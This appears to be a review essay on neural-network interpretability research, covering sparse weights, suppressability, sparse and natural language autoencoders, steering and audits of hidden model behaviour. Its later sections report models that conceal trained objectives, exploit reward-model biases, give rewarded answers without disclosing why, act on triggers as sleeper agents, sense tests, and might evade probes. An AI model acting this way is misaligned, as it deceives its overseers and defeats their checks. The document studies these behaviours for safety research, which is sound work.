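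Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 100 units. If restoring it only where the description applies reduces that increase to 10 units, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. To pass, a description had to account for at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of the text.

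| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Part of the gap exists because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, but that is also part of why dense models are hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test, although some may have roles that a short rule about nearby words can't express.

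Together, these studies support Pope's view that sparse connections make networks easier to interpret, but not his expectation that this would come with little loss of performance.

### Suppressability

Pope's other proposal was his measure, suppressability. He took it from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, who looked for the neurons that BERT, a language model from Google, uses to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer:

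Attr(wᵢ) = w̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ] dα.

Here w̄ᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(x) is the probability that BERT assigns to the right answer when the neuron's activation is x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. The total is P(w̄ᵢ) − P(0), so if the probability is 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.10. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

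They put each fact in several different ways and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. They then switched those neurons off and calculated how far the probability of the right answer fell:

suppression ratio = (P before − P after) / P before.

A fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.45 gives a ratio of 25%. The average ratio was 29%, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen only for their high activation. An earlier version of the paper reported 37%, according to Synced (2021). Google trained BERT with dropout, so spare copies of the facts may be one reason most of the probability remained.

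Suppressability is the average of these ratios, and Pope proposed using it to compare networks. Researchers could retrain a model with different designs and see which scored highest. They could also train on the measure directly, because they can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it. Training would then widen the gap between the model's normal answers and its answers with the credited neurons turned off. Pope hoped this would concentrate each piece of knowledge in the neurons the method identifies.

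A network could keep its knowledge as tangled as before but pass every answer through one extra neuron that acts as a gate. Switching off the gate would remove the answer, so suppressability would be nearly perfect, but nobody would understand the network any better. Pope warned about this kind of problem with the plan, and therefore wanted independent measures to check against.

Later work raised doubts about the measure even for networks that weren't trained on it. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar and found one BERT neuron linked to "this" and "that", and another linked to "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected. But it also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to. Niu and colleagues concluded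 that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together, and that calling this knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification".

They also found that the changes in probability rarely changed the model's choice. Switching off the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of its choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. A suppression ratio of 29% would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which may still be the highest of any answer. Suppressability is therefore best read as a measure of how well a network suits current tools, which is how Pope described it at one point.

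In 2022, one edition of Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup covered research that uses explanations to guide training. Most of the explanations were *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's answer. Pope had assumed that a good explanation method should be correct for any network. After reading the papers, he concluded that it was probably a good idea to also train the network to fit the method. For example, a network can be trained so that changing the unhighlighted parts of an image has little effect on its answer.

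In one of the papers, training a network to match people's highlights improved its answers to questions about pictures, but random highlights worked about as well, so the benefit had little to do with better explanations.

Pope suggested a test of how easily a network can evade an interpretability method. Researchers would penalise the network whenever the method's map highlights features that the network needs for the right answer. If the network stays accurate while the map shows it ignoring those features, it has evaded the method. If its accuracy collapses, the method is hard to evade. The same test would suit suppressability, because training on that measure could also push the network to evade it.

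### Putting knowledge in removable parts

Developers can avoid some of that risk by deciding in advance where a network should store certain knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method called *selective gradient masking* for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. They reserve a small part of the model for it and treat the training text in three ways:

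- Text labelled as dangerous can change only the weights in the reserved part.
- The model processes text labelled as safe with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to manage without it.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the reserved part is set to zero. Unlabelled dangerous text also mostly changes the reserved part, so the method still works well when some labels are missing.

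Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%, a much smaller loss of efficiency than weight-sparse training causes. The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of further training to regain its biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from an already trained model.

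In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that have already learned the dangerous material. They used *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. They added new experts, trained them to take over the hazardous knowledge, and then removed them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a general test changed by less than 3 points.

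This is the closest that engineers have come to the regional specialisation that Pope admired in brains, and it achieves much of what he wanted from suppressability with little loss of performance. But it gives them control without much understanding of the model. They have to specify the subject in advance, and they can remove a model's knowledge of biology without knowing how it represents any biological fact.

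## How well can researchers now understand and change trained networks?

A commenter on *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* distinguished "ersatz" interpretability, which gives clues about a network, from "real" interpretability, which is complete understanding of it. A probe that usually detects when an AI system is thinking about blueberries would be ersatz. It would sometimes be wrong, for instance when the system imagined blueberries without seeing any, but the commenter still wanted such a probe for every word in the dictionary.

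Pope saw explanation as a matter of degree, with a better explanation covering more of the factors behind a network's behaviour in a form that lets people predict what the network will do. By that standard, researchers have much better clues than they had in 2021, but they still can't fully explain even a tiny language model.

### From activations to features

Pope's first example of progress was OpenAI's work on image networks, in which researchers studied individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made this harder. A popular remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the first network's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary.

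The earlier example of superposition had two neurons and three concepts, with the patterns (1, 0) for cars, (−0.5, 0.87) for cats and (−0.5, −0.87) for trees. A picture of a car and a cat gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). A sparse autoencoder has to learn the three patterns and work out which of them are present:

1. It turns the activations h into a strength fᵢ for each feature, with no strength below zero.
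2. It multiplies each feature's pattern dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where λ is a constant that the researchers choose.

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second discourages the use of features. Without the second term, the answer would be ambiguous. One car and one cat give (0.5, 0.87), but so do two cars, two cats and a tree, because the three patterns add up to zero. The strengths total 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours one car and one cat.

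In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) report that researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. They warn that an autoencoder that copies a model's activations accurately may not have captured the model's computation, because it may have found features that the model never uses. A sensible label for a feature is therefore still a hypothesis, which researchers have to test by changing the feature and watching what the model does.

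### Tracing an answer

*Attribution graphs*, which Anthropic introduced for language models in 2025, explain a single answer by linking the features that contributed to it. Researchers run the model on a prompt and express its activations as features. They then use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest links as a graph.

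In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder to investigate an odd response from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked the model to calculate a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

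Nobody could tell from the response alone whether the model had missed the tool's result or overridden it. The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, before it had called the tool. Both this early result and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output influenced the answer, but the early result had more influence, so the model gave the sum it had already worked out instead of the tool's.

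That explains one answer well, but it doesn't show when the model would rely on the tool instead. Producing such explanations also takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of feature dictionary for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time.

An explanation that held for every input would have to come from the weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an attempt to find one for a model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. The researchers wrote out the direct effects of words, positions and features on one another and on the output as about 331 million "virtual" weights, many of which were misleading. For example, after the letters IN in ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict E. The largest direct weight from IN instead favours "utions", which never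 follows IN in the training text, but other parts of the model outweigh it.

The researchers could remove the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect and barely worsen the model's predictions. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the model's own weights, so a full description in these terms would be longer than the model itself. A better choice of features might shorten the description.

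Even a short and convincing explanation of a network may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned group operations, which are mathematical operations such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how the networks did this. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found that both were incomplete.

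### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original image circuits, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata thinks the field misread the best-known evidence for superposition, a 2019 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this mixture, but Cammarata says none do.

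Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

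For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (separately counting the two directions in which a neuron can act), another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools explain part of the difference, and so does seeing how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated.

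If Cammarata is right, Pope's claim about existing networks was too cautious. The InceptionV1 result is also the best support so far for Pope's main thesis, because engineers introduced the architectural changes to help networks learn and got interpretability as a side effect. Pope's theory about size would be less well supported.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons can be described concisely and predicted. But the 2023 study of nine image networks found no such improvement since InceptionV1, so this is far from settled. Even if researchers knew what every neuron responds to, they would still need to work out how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

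### Steering and editing

Researchers can often change a network without understanding it in much detail. In *steering*, they change its activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but gives in when the patient blames stress. To make it stand firm, researchers collect pairs of texts in which a speaker either keeps to honest advice or abandons it to please someone. They record the model's activations for each text at one layer and calculate the average difference, v. Then they add a multiple of v as the model writes:

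h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

Steering takes little compute, and it can make models more honest and less sycophantic. But a steering direction that works on one set of examples often works less well on a related task, and there is no warning when it stops working. According to the survey, written instructions also often control a model better than methods that alter its internals. Steering is therefore often a poor way to control a model's traits, though it is good evidence that some of them have simple internal representations.

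Researchers have made clearer progress on editing facts, which Pope had seen in the work on knowledge neurons. In a later method called ROME, they scramble the model's internal representation of a prompt so that it can no longer give the answer. They then restore the normal activations one layer at a time to find the layer that does most to bring the answer back, and edit the weights there. Early versions damaged the model's other abilities, but Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced this damage and make more effective edits.

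### Activations in ordinary language

Several groups now train language models to describe activations in words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainer models on examples, such as a direction in a model's activations that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, for which a good explanation is "city names". It reports that the explainers also did well on directions they hadn't seen in training. This approach needs examples with known answers, which are hard to get for most of what goes on inside a model.

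Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with *natural language autoencoders*. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One receives an activation vector h (the list of activations at one point in the text) and describes it in words. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as

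FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean vector).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

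The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable. The researchers could check claims about the text itself, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

The researchers tested whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour. When asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about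 half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit had changed something about how the model represented its situation, and that changed its answer.

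The method has also helped to fix a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, long before it replied, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some.

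Words can carry much less information than the direct link from an AI system to a human brain that Pope had in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect describer, and the concepts people lack are the most likely to be lost. Other methods share this limit. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, but only as words or parts of words, even after Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy data.

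### Finding what a model hides

Safety researchers most want to know what a model doesn't write down. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether the method's description of any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

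But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than the model had expressed in its responses. The 50 points covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

**The auditing game.** Anthropic also built a model with a hidden objective so that investigators could try to uncover it. The company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about 52 biases in *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model might add chocolate to a recipe because, according to the documents, reward models give such recipes higher scores. To win, an investigator had to discover that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting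 them.

In an earlier study, AI investigators succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the fake documents and failed when it hadn't. The autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search for incriminating text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026, investigators with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But investigators who could search only the early training text, which included the fake documents, did well without either tool.

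The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. It had already learned the contents of the fake documents, and its training may have taught it to output what it had learned. Auditors could still use the method, since they could copy a real suspect model in the same way. The choice of layer is a bigger practical problem, because at a later layer the descriptions included individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

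In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make up to ten guesses each time. Using only ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50%. They used another AI model to generate many varied prompts and showed the investigator the responses, without using any information from inside the model being examined.

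Tools that read or changed the model's internals had mixed results. The best one gave written answers to questions about the model's activations. In one group of models, it beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours and raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that with many tools, the investigator got the right evidence but failed to use it. Their test came out two months before natural language autoencoders, so it didn't include them.

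**Probes for deception.** Simple probes can also detect some hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Ordinary tests missed the behaviour, but probes detected it in the models' activations. Barez and colleagues warn that such monitoring can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that capable models might learn to evade it.

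It is much harder to show that a model isn't deceptive than to show that it is. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the remaining 70%. Ruling out a problem therefore takes something close to real interpretability, though ersatz interpretability can reveal one.

### Is the work useful?

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was urgent, and set the goal of something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal an AI model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had given researchers a real chance of reaching it, but worried that AI was advancing faster than interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called it an awkward time for the field. Its successes were multiplying, but its researchers had grown used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

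Charbel-Raphaël's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, one of the best-known critiques, challenged the main ways in which interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and recommended other research. A commenter fairly objected that the post asserted the value of these alternatives without arguing for it, but interpretability could be of little use even if the alternatives were no better. Direct comparisons like the one by Sheshadri and colleagues are more informative, and theirs mostly favours the sceptics.

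By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability, which means choosing a safety problem first and measuring progress on it (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the new approach as work on testable tasks with current models. The team had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

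Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks completely, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now gave more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that interpretability has become more necessary, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it is doing.

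Two leading teams with strong reasons to want real interpretability have decided that looking for clues is a better use of their time for now, though neither team's change of course proves that real interpretability is impossible. Barez and colleagues call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They want researchers to state how much of a model they have examined, and to combine interpretability with tests of the model's behaviour.
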